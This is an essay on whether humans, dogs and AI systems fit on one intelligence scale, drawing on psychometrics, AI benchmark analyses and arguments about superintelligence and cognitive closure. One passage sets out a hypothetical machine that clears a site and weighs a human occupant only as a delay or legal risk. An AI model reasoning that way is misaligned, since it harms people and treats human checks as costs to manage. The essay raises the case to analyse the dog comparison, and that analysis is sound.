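In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, and much better on problems that involved learning from others or understanding them. An overall score would put the children first without showing that nearly all of their lead came from the social tasks.

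Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, were more open to a single dimension of intelligence. They reviewed evidence for *g* in nonhuman animals and for *G*, a factor on which whole species differ. *G* would appear if species that did better on one task also tended to do better on others. A reliable *G* covering dogs and people would come close to the single scale needed to rank humans with dogs.

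The review drew a good deal of criticism. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and argue that biologists can't infer from it how minds work or how they evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) also raise concerns about ranking species, and make a broader objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden is the researcher who found the factor in border collies. One can accept that some collies are generally cleverer than others and still doubt that collies and humans belong on the same scale.

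A single scale that works for people may not work for other species, as clothes sizes show. People with long arms tend to have long legs and broad chests, so one label from small to extra large covers most of the differences between a tailor's customers. A gibbon has very long arms and short legs, so it would need extra-large sleeves and small trousers, and measuring more people wouldn't help the tailor find its overall size.

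Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing groups, called measurement invariance. In the usual model, a test-taker's score on a test is

score = τ + λ × ability + error

where τ is the score to expect from someone with an ability of zero on the chosen scale, and λ, the loading, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The errors average out to zero. To compare the average ability of two groups, a tester needs τ and λ for each test to be the same in both. Otherwise two test-takers of equal ability will get different scores merely because they belong to different groups. Equal loadings alone would let the tester compare differences within one group with differences within the other, but not the groups' averages.

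Suppose people score 50 + 10 × ability in both mathematics and vocabulary, ignoring measurement error. Machines follow the same rule in mathematics, but they score 80 + 10 × ability in vocabulary because they have read so much. Within each group, the two tests correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all the variance. But by the human scoring rule, a machine that scores 50 in mathematics and 80 in vocabulary matches the average person in mathematics and is three units of ability ahead in vocabulary. We can't use the general factors to choose between these results, even though each factor fits its own group perfectly.

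With dogs and people, researchers can't even check whether the loadings match, because the tests that reveal differences within one species reveal none within the other. Almost every adult would walk round the collies' barrier at once, and every dog would score zero on a vocabulary test.

### The same analysis on AI models

AI researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Ilić and Gignac treated 591 models the way one would treat human test-takers. The twelve tests included school mathematics, history, medicine and choosing the sensible ending to a short description. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both the average correlation and the share of variance are well above the figures for humans.

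Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons. The models' scores were very reliable, partly because some of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions and a model doesn't get tired. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, and none measured spatial ability. This similarity probably isn't the whole explanation, since even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another only at about 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability" because the models might have learned a great deal without being able to handle new problems, as can happen with a well-taught pupil.

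The researchers had expected four narrower abilities under the general one, but that model failed. They used a bifactor model instead, in which each test score depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its group of tests. The calculation assumes these factors are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026), which proposes this type of model for AI benchmarks, concedes that real capabilities probably don't separate so neatly.

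How strongly tests correlate depends as much on who takes them as on which tests are chosen. The models in the sample ranged from tiny to very large, and the larger ones tended to do better. If a psychologist gave a set of tests to people ranging from four-year-olds to university students, the scores would all correlate strongly because the older people would do better on everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, but similarly warns that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

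Krakauer tried to remove the effect of newer models being better. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, the share fell to 77%, so a strong general component remained.

Krakauer also divided the models by period, using four benchmarks. The general component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. He links the fall to the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which pulled ahead more on some tests than on others. He may be right, but he admits that four models are too few to confirm it. Models from a short period also differ less in overall ability, which by itself tends to lower the general component's share.

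Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities needs more caution, because his method itself produces negative correlations. When he takes the general component out of the five-benchmark data, the leftover scores correlate at −0.24 on average, and he treats the negative correlations as signs of real trade-offs. But the five tests have nearly equal weights, so each model's leftover scores must add up to almost zero, and a model with points left over on one test must be short on others. If the leftover scores vary by about the same amount on each test, the average correlation has to be close to −0.25, whatever the models are like. The exceptions are more informative, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively after the subtraction, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53.

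Other recent analyses also find one large factor, but they disagree about whether there are more. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, and up to three components are larger than random data would produce. An earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three correlated factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts come partly from the choice of benchmarks. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI, which may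 need different tests.

### What the general factor in AI might be

Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same line. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

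where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If C is far above D it should score nearly 100%. Two models don't have to take the same test to get comparable scores, as long as other models link their tests together.

Epoch AI's index is close to the interval scale that the dog comparison would need, provided the curve has the right shape. Its zero is arbitrary, because Epoch set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150 points, and could have chosen any other two numbers. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable. Epoch calls a single score on the index "an abstract number" when taken alone.

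The index also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explains about half of the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second is only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they do well on multi-step computer tasks, such as office work in a simulated company, but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

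The analyst offers two explanations for the large first component. One deep ability might underlie all the tasks, so that a company that improves it gets better results everywhere. Or there might be many separate abilities, and companies might be paying to improve them all because their customers want them all. The scores would look roughly the same either way. This is the same dispute Spearman had with Thomson, with companies' budgets as an additional possible cause.

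The Claude component slightly supports the second explanation. Anthropic worked hard on programming agents, and its models did not become equally outstanding at advanced mathematics. As the analyst says, this evidence is weak, because a model could have a deep common ability as well as a few specialised skills. But if the second explanation is mostly right, a steadily rising index would show that companies keep adding abilities to their models, not that the models are moving up a scale that also ranks dogs and people.

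People are hard to fit on the index. Most people do very well on certain visual puzzles that many models have failed, but score near chance on graduate-level science questions that models answer well. Each of these questions would therefore need one difficulty rating for people and another for models. This problem, a failure of measurement invariance, would remain even if the index ranked AI models perfectly.

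### Uneven profiles and the house cat

Psychologists can partly predict a person's result on one test from their results on other tests. Such predictions are less reliable for AI models, because many have some very strong abilities and some very weak ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" is uneven in this way.

Under one way of testing it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better on a test that is very hard for people than on an easier one. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Very few people could solve even one of these problems. The model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive games, all of which humans can solve.

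The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing what information the model keeps available as it works.

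So most of the apparent weakness disappeared when the software around the model, called the harness, changed. A person also does better at a long puzzle with a pen and paper, and examiners have to decide whether to allow them. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the better one seems more relevant for judging what a machine can do, since anyone who builds a powerful system will use the best software available. Weak spots can also disappear quickly over time. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was about 0.5%.

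Neither test resembles anything a dog does, but the Animal-AI Environment comes closer. In this simulated arena, an agent has to reach food, sometimes by going round a barrier or remembering where the food disappeared. Its designers adapted many of the tasks from experiments on animals. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), gave the same tasks to children aged six to ten and to AI agents from a competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did better at detours and keeping track of hidden objects.

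The detours simulate the problem that Arden and Adams set their collies, but a collie's time around a real barrier isn't comparable with an agent's score. The agents were also small systems trained for the competition, so their results are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

In June 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at a conference in Paris that AI had not yet reached the intelligence of a dog. The following year he compared it unfavourably with a house cat. He argued that systems trained on text had little grasp of the physical world, whereas a cat can plan a jump and foresee where it will land. His ranking of humans first, dogs second and machines last is one of six possible orders, and it depends on giving physical skills heavy weight.

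Since then, models have gone from struggling with school mathematics to solving research problems, and from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of its games. A current model is far ahead of a dog on any list of tasks that gives much weight to language, mathematics or programming. LeCun's claim now looks wrong as an overall ranking under most weightings people would choose. The claim is harder to dismiss if it is about acting in the physical world, because the new results come from tasks on a computer.

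LeCun has kept to a related position. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). That prediction is about a method and could be true even if the models already beat dogs at most things. The older claim would be simpler to test, at least in principle. Someone could hide a ball in an unfamiliar house and send in a dog, then a robot running a current model.

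## Whether a far more able judge would see humans and dogs as alike

Even if all minds fit on one line and a machine stands very far up it, the argument for the dog comparison still needs its third premise, that such a machine would see humans and dogs as alike in intelligence. People who find this plausible often have a particular picture in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used it in his lectures and explained it in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, now online at Read the Sequences.

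### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The first runs from the village idiot to Einstein, the whole range of minds we deal with socially. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the two men almost together, and continues far to the right. He places the men so close because their brains have the same parts and differ by "engine tweaks" at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. He writes that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart, and that "our descendants may not see much of a difference either".

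A chimp can't tell who is the better physicist because it knows no physics. Our descendants will presumably know more than we do, so the chimp's failure is no evidence that they would fail too. If they see little difference, it must be because the difference is small or doesn't interest them.

Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence*, as Brundage noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). In a quote collected by organism.earth, Bostrom says that in a less parochial view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". He also made the comparison in a talk, partly transcribed by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (*Nick Bostrom TED talk*). He described researchers working for many years to build an AI as intelligent as a mouse, many more to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of the village idiot.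 "A few moments later" the AI is beyond Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist. Distances on Bostrom's line represent amounts of work, while those on Yudkowsky's represent differences in brain design.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter rejected the spacing when he saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006. He thought Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he associated the right-hand end with the planet-sized computers and galactic minds of science fiction. Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that this is "generalization from fictional evidence".

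The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for newcomers, puts invented numbers on both kinds of line. On the everyday scale, rats have 10 points, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, the average human 100 and Einstein 200. On a scale meant to reflect evolution and neuroscience, rats have 30, chimps 60, the village idiot 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. The FAQ then describes a hypothetical machine as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot, which would have 340 points on the first scale and 110 on the second.

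On the second scale, the average human is 12 points below this machine and the rat is 80 points below it. Dogs don't appear in the FAQ, but anywhere between rats and chimps would put them at least 50 points below the machine. So this scale places all humans close together, and much closer to the machine than to any animal. The FAQ suggests that such a machine might have the kind of advantage over us that we have over lions. That doesn't follow from the second scale, where the machine is 10 points above Einstein and the village idiot is 30 points above a chimp.

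If the machine were much further along the line, at 10,000 points, say, the average human and the rat would both be about 9,900 points below it. They would still be 68 points apart, and it isn't obvious why the machine should have trouble detecting that difference.

### How wide the human range is

*The range of human intelligence*, by the AI research group AI Impacts, defends something closer to Hofstadter's view. It distinguishes how well people perform from how hard it is to build a machine that performs as well. It concludes that human performance covers a wide range compared with the range of performance below it, even though human brains are very similar. Similarity in design is weak evidence of similarity in ability. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person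 can have much the same cognitive architecture as a living one.

If Bostrom's story were right in general, AI should cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks in a series of pages. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from beginner level in 1957 to a rating above any human's in 2006. The page on English draughts gives about 38 years, ending in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion before he withdrew because of illness. Grace (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, ending in 2017. Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner level to that of a strong professional, which may still be below the very best.

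The medical example is harder to interpret. According to Johnson's page on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, programs that look for it needed "around ten years" to go from just below expert level to slightly above it. But Johnson dates the first program to 1996 and the expert-level one to late 2016, twenty years later. Neither figure covers the whole human range, because the first program was already close to the experts. This gap is common because researchers often test a program only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out.

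Image classification is the only case in the series where programs moved quickly through the human range. According to the AI Impacts page on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, programs passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person in 2015. The untrained level comes from only five people, who put the right label among their five guesses for between 74% and 89% of the pictures. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of a single annotator. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, objects that people lose marks for not knowing the names of dog breeds, although they can describe the dog in great detail. The computer sometimes names the breed, but at other times it mistakes the dog for a flatweave rug.

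AI Impacts knows most about board games, and it acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training may affect it less. Its series also ends in 2020, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from about 0.5% to 62.7% took only six months. Still, the decades it took in chess, draughts and Go are hard to reconcile with "a few moments later" as a general rule.

The range of human intelligence looks wide or narrow depending on which tasks count. The commenter bob unwin9 observes that Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native languages effortlessly as children, understand what other people want and believe, and know how ordinary objects behave. On a test of these abilities, the two would score close together, with a dog far behind on language. On a test of theoretical physics, Einstein would be far ahead of both.

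*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, takes the second kind of test to its extreme. It disputes Yudkowsky's chart, arguing that at many tasks the median person is much nearer to a beginner than to the best in the world. At some tasks, such as inventing general relativity or solving the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, it places the median person nearer to a chimpanzee or even a rock, because none of them can contribute anything. These examples are meant to show how far the best humans are above the rest of us, but they also give the third premise its most tempting support, because most people and all dogs would get the same mark on a Millennium Prize problem.

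### A test that is too hard for both

Psychologists call it a floor effect when a test fails to separate two candidates because it is far too hard for both. AI Impacts mentions a round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in which one entrant scored 100 and a third of the entrants scored zero. A dog would also have scored zero, but that would not show that those entrants knew no more mathematics than a dog.

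The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that makes the effect easy to calculate. It gives the chance *P* that a candidate answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. Epoch AI's index uses this curve, with α set to 1 here. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Using the model to compare humans with dogs assumes that their abilities fit on a single scale with equal units, which they may not.

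In this invented example, a dog has an ability of −4, a human 0 and a machine 8, so the machine is twice as far above the human as the human is above the dog. The table gives the expected number of correct answers for each on four tests of 100 questions. The questions within each test are equally difficult.

| Difficulty of the questions | Dog | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 99.97 | 100 | 100 |
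| −2 | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 98 |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 50 |

On the hardest test, which is matched to the machine's level, the human and the dog will almost certainly both score zero. A judge who looked only at these marks would find humans no different from dogs. On the test of difficulty −2, the human gets 88 and the dog 12, and the same judge would probably group the human with the machine. Their abilities are the same in both tests, so the choice of questions alone can make humans seem no different from dogs.

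On the easiest test, with questions of difficulty −12, all three candidates get full or nearly full marks. If the zeros that the human and the dog get on the hard test showed that a human is no more intelligent than a dog, these scores would show that the machine is no more intelligent than a dog either.

The human and the dog still differ on the hard test. In the Rasch model, the human's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are about 55 times the dog's, whatever the question's difficulty. With 30,000 questions of difficulty 8, the human could expect about 10 correct answers and the dog about 0.2, so even this test would eventually separate them. A competent examiner would use easier questions, because far fewer would be needed, and a machine that is better than humans at virtually every cognitive task should be able to do the same.

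Researchers who compare people with current AI systems have a version of the same problem. According to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), nobody had an absolute measure of how difficult a picture was to recognise, and without one it is hard to judge how close a model is to human ability. A model and a person can score similarly on easy pictures but very differently on harder ones.

### Chess players and the engine

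Chess players have real ratings on a scale of this kind, the Elo system. A player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the Rasch curve again, with an opponent in place of a question and a different unit.

Reasonable round chess ratings are 3600 for an engine (a chess-playing program), 2800 for a champion and 1600 for a club player. AI Impacts gives 3558 for the best program in July 2020 and 2882 for the highest human rating ever recorded, and Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a strong club player at 1800.

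The champion can expect 99.9 points from 100 games against the club player. In 100 games against the engine, the champion can expect about 1 point and the club player about 0.001, or one draw in every 50,000 games. If each played the engine ten times, both would probably lose every game. Someone who saw only those results might miss the difference in skill between the two and decide that the engine is so far above human players that they are all equal by comparison.

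By the ratings, the champion is closer to the engine than to the club player, at 800 points below the engine and 1,200 above the club player. A player who loses nearly every game to a stronger opponent may still be closer to that opponent than to the players they beat.

The moves also give the engine far more information than the results do, because it can calculate how much worse each move was than the best one available. Suppose the champion's moves lose an average of a tenth of a pawn each and the club player's lose half a pawn. The engine could then usually tell the two players apart from a game or two, without playing against either. Players already use engines this way to find their mistakes. A spectator who barely knows the rules could not do the same, because a champion's quiet move and a club player's quiet mistake look much alike to him.

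There may also be a limit to how far machines can surpass us at chess. Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, thinks ratings will never go above about 4000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), he argues that chess is "essentially a draw", so once a player can always steer the game to a draw, no opponent of similar strength can beat it. The best human rating is about 1,400 points above the 1500 that AI Impacts quotes for an average player and, if Friedel is right, about 1,100 points below the ceiling.

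Friedel's figure of 4000 is an estimate, and nobody has proved that chess is a draw. The evidence is firmer for draughts, where a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer showed in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. No machine, however intelligent, could do better than a draw from the opening position against a perfect opponent. It could still get better at beating people who make mistakes, as AI Impacts notes, but it would have to attend to which mistakes they make. These limits come from the rules of the games, so we can infer little from them about science or politics, where nobody knows what perfect play would be.

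### Whether a better judge makes finer distinctions

The chess engine example points to a general argument against the third premise. People who are better at a task can usually judge more finely how others perform it. A good piano teacher, for example, hears differences between two beginners that their parents miss. Similarly, people tell dogs from mice more easily than a mouse could. A superintelligence should therefore see more differences between a human and a dog than we do.

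A reasonable objection is that a mind built for enormous problems might be coarse about small ones, just as instruments built for large quantities often measure small quantities poorly. A weighbridge for lorries that reads in steps of 20 kilograms will show zero for both a cat and a terrier, although a kitchen scale would tell them apart.

A superintelligent machine could test humans and dogs on problems far below its own level, just as a mathematics professor can test children on arithmetic. It would surely also be much better than we are at working out what another creature can understand. Even children can tell humans from dogs by their abilities, so a machine that couldn't would be worse than a child at judging other creatures.

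The definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, so a machine could excel at everything except judging animals and people. That would be a strange gap, since the machine could learn the skill from books and film, and even current language models can describe what a person can do that a dog can't. Even with this gap, the machine would group humans with dogs because of a weakness, while the comparison is supposed to follow from its great intelligence.

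### When the difference isn't worth noticing

The better defense of the comparison is that the machine could tell humans from dogs but wouldn't bother to. A clerk who sells ferry tickets by vehicle length may put a hearse and an ice-cream van in the same class, even though he can see the difference. Most people treat dog breeds in much the same way. Karlsson complains that ImageNet's labels penalize people for stopping at "dog", which is usually as much as they need to know.

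Whether a judge should look more closely depends on what it would do with the answer. Suppose clearing a site is worth 10 units to a machine, and the site has one occupant, equally likely to be a dog or a human. The delay caused by a dog would reduce that value by 1 unit, and the delay caused by a human would reduce it by 4. The machine would still gain 9 or 6 units, so it would clear the site in either case, and finding out which occupant is there has no value to it.

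Now suppose the human would reduce the machine's gain by 15 units, because he would call a lawyer. If the machine goes ahead without checking, it gains 9 units half the time and loses 5 the other half, for an average gain of 2. If it checks first and leaves the site alone when it finds a human, it averages 4.5. Telling a human from a dog is therefore worth up to 2.5 units to the machine.

Whether a machine would group humans with dogs depends on more than its intelligence. Humans can make an offer, go to court, cut the power or build a rival machine, and dogs can't. A machine that still depended on people, or had to worry about them, would therefore have good reason to class them separately. So would a machine that wanted to look after both, since chocolate is a treat for humans but poisonous to dogs. A machine is most likely to group them together if it cares about neither and has nothing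 to hope or fear from either.

This reply supports only one of the three readings of the claim, indifference, in which the machine can tell humans from dogs but has no use for the difference. It doesn't support equality, because the ferry clerk doesn't believe that a hearse is an ice-cream van. It doesn't support proportion either, because in the invented Rasch figures a test of difficulty −2 gives the human 88 and the dog 12 whether the machine's lead over the human is 4, 8 or 80. How likely indifference is depends on the machine's goals and on whether people can still get in its way.

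## Whether some thinking is closed to humans as algebra is to dogs

A dog could look at x + 3 = 5 all its life without working out that x is 2, whereas a ten-year-old who can't solve it at first can often learn to within a few days. Philosophers use the term cognitive closure for a mind's inability to grasp a concept however much time and help it has. If some of a superintelligence's thinking were closed to humans in this way, the comparison with dogs would be right in an important respect, even if the machine could easily tell humans from dogs.

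### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge distinguished being slower from being unable by describing two kinds of superhuman mind. The weak kind is a mind like ours that runs much faster. He pictured a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually get out. The strong kind would need more than speed. To convey the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live a thousand years in less than nine hours, but Vinge asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

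A dog sped up and left alone for a thousand years would probably not invent algebra. But a Stone Age hunter in the same position might not either, so the example exaggerates the contrast with humans. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has had algebra for perhaps 4,000 of those years. Unlike the dog, though, the hunter could learn algebra from someone who already knew it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system, like a vastly larger and better organised version of today's scientific community. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Only this third form directly raises the question of whether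 some thinking is closed to humans. As evidence that minds differ in quality, Bostrom points to animals and to people with narrow deficits, such as those with congenital amusia, who can't hum or recognise a simple tune. By the same reasoning, there could be useful mental abilities that all humans lack without noticing.

He also argues that each form could in time build the other two. Humanity, which is a slow collective, might therefore build a machine whose thinking no human could follow.

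### The case that every mind has limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn set out the idea of closure in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*. A theory is closed to a kind of mind if that mind can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Some of what a monkey can grasp is closed to a rat, and some of what we can grasp is closed to a monkey. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be free of such limits. He proposed that the link between brain and consciousness is closed to us. Introspection shows us only experiences and studying the brain shows us only neurons, so he thinks neither can give us a concept that joins the two.

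The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar distinction between problems, which humans can hope to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond our minds. In one of his examples, rats can learn many mazes but will never learn one where the right path depends on prime numbers. Chomsky adds that limits come with abilities, just as the genes that make an embryo grow arms also stop it from growing wings.

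The argument from animals is a decent induction. Every other species we know of is unable to understand some ideas, and our brains evolved by the same process from much the same materials. Our ancestors didn't need to understand quantum mechanics to survive and reproduce, so it would be surprising if natural selection had happened to produce a mind that could understand everything.

Still, the fact that our minds have limits does not show that some concepts are closed to us. A small memory is a limit, but a notebook helps with it. A long failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that the problem is beyond us. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread, went unproved for 167 years, until a mathematician obtained a proof with a machine's help in November 2026.

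Daniel Dennett made another objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them, but humans can state the problem of consciousness and argue about what would count as an answer. This weakens McGinn's example more than his general claim, because there could still be other subjects we can't even ask about.

### The claim that humans can understand anything

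The physicist David Deutsch argues that no thinking is closed to humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that we can come to understand anything that any mind can understand. Part of his case rests on a result that dates back to Alan Turing in 1936, which is that some quite simple machines can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the program's instructions one at a time. If understanding is a kind of computation, then a human could do whatever a superintelligence does when it understands something. The machine's only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can use tools to add to their own.

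But it's possible to carry out a program without understanding what it does. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with only 22 rules. Each rule uses the symbol the machine is reading and its current state, one of four, to determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys, so a very patient trainer might be able to teach a dog 22 rules about coloured cards. With enough cards and time, that dog could carry out any computation, including one that solves equations, without knowing any algebra.

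So if universality were enough for understanding, dogs could learn algebra. Deutsch also claims that people can create and criticise new explanations without limit. History gives him some support, since humans have come to understand curved space and the chemistry of stars, which were no use to anyone on the savannah. But a record of successes can't rule out ideas beyond human reach, because it includes only the ideas people have reached.

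Suppose Deutsch is right, and a machine produces a proof that would take a thousand years to read. Fifty mathematicians could each read a fiftieth of it in twenty years. If they all reported that their parts were sound, we would have good reason to believe the theorem. But none of them would know why it was true, because each would have read only a small part of the proof.

A single reader who lived for a thousand years would also struggle, because people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. A step that depends on forty earlier results is hard to take in, even with all forty written down in front of the reader.

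Better concepts can sometimes shorten the work enormously. Adding up every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, at five seconds per addition, takes about 58 days nonstop. With the formula n(n + 1)/2, it takes less than a minute. A thousand-year proof might likewise have a short version that nobody has found yet, but this isn't guaranteed, because in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some short statements have only proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Machines face this limit too, but they can read much longer proofs than we can. A human could follow a proof that only machines could get through only in the sense that anyone can count to a trillion, which takes about 32,000 years at one number a second.

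### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess offers the best direct test of whether people can learn ideas that a superhuman machine found on its own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, and taught the concepts to four leading grandmasters.

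AlphaZero's network represents a position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took cases where the program preferred one line of play to another and recorded these numbers along both lines. A concept, in their sense, is a direction *v* for which

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at each step. Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. Schut (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, the version that appeared in the journal *PNAS*, compares the search for meaningful new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack.

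The researchers therefore filtered the candidate concepts twice. They kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested the ideas were new to people. They also tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of the network, using example positions, and dropped the concept if that version didn't improve.

The grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied similar positions together with AlphaZero's preferred play, and finally chose moves in new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first, though some gained much more than others. Nobody gave them a definition or name for the concepts.

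With only four players, the improvement could be chance. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. There was also no comparison group that practised on the positions without seeing AlphaZero's play, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone. The players' scores measured agreement with the program, which is not quite the same as understanding its reasons or winning more games.

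Even if the gains are real, the second filter limits what we can infer from them about whether some thinking is closed to humans. The researchers had already discarded every concept that a weaker network failed to learn. The grandmasters' success suggests that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but any concepts closed to humans would be among those discarded.

### Finding, checking and understanding a proof

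A mathematician can find a proof, check that each step is valid, and understand why the theorem is true. Until recently, the person who found a proof usually also checked and understood it. In 2026 AI companies began to publish proofs for which no one person had done all three.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired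 fourteen, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics.

A computer can check a proof without helping anyone understand it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the paper and the Lean proof don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones. A mathematician could therefore spend months learning to understand the paper's proof, which no computer has checked.

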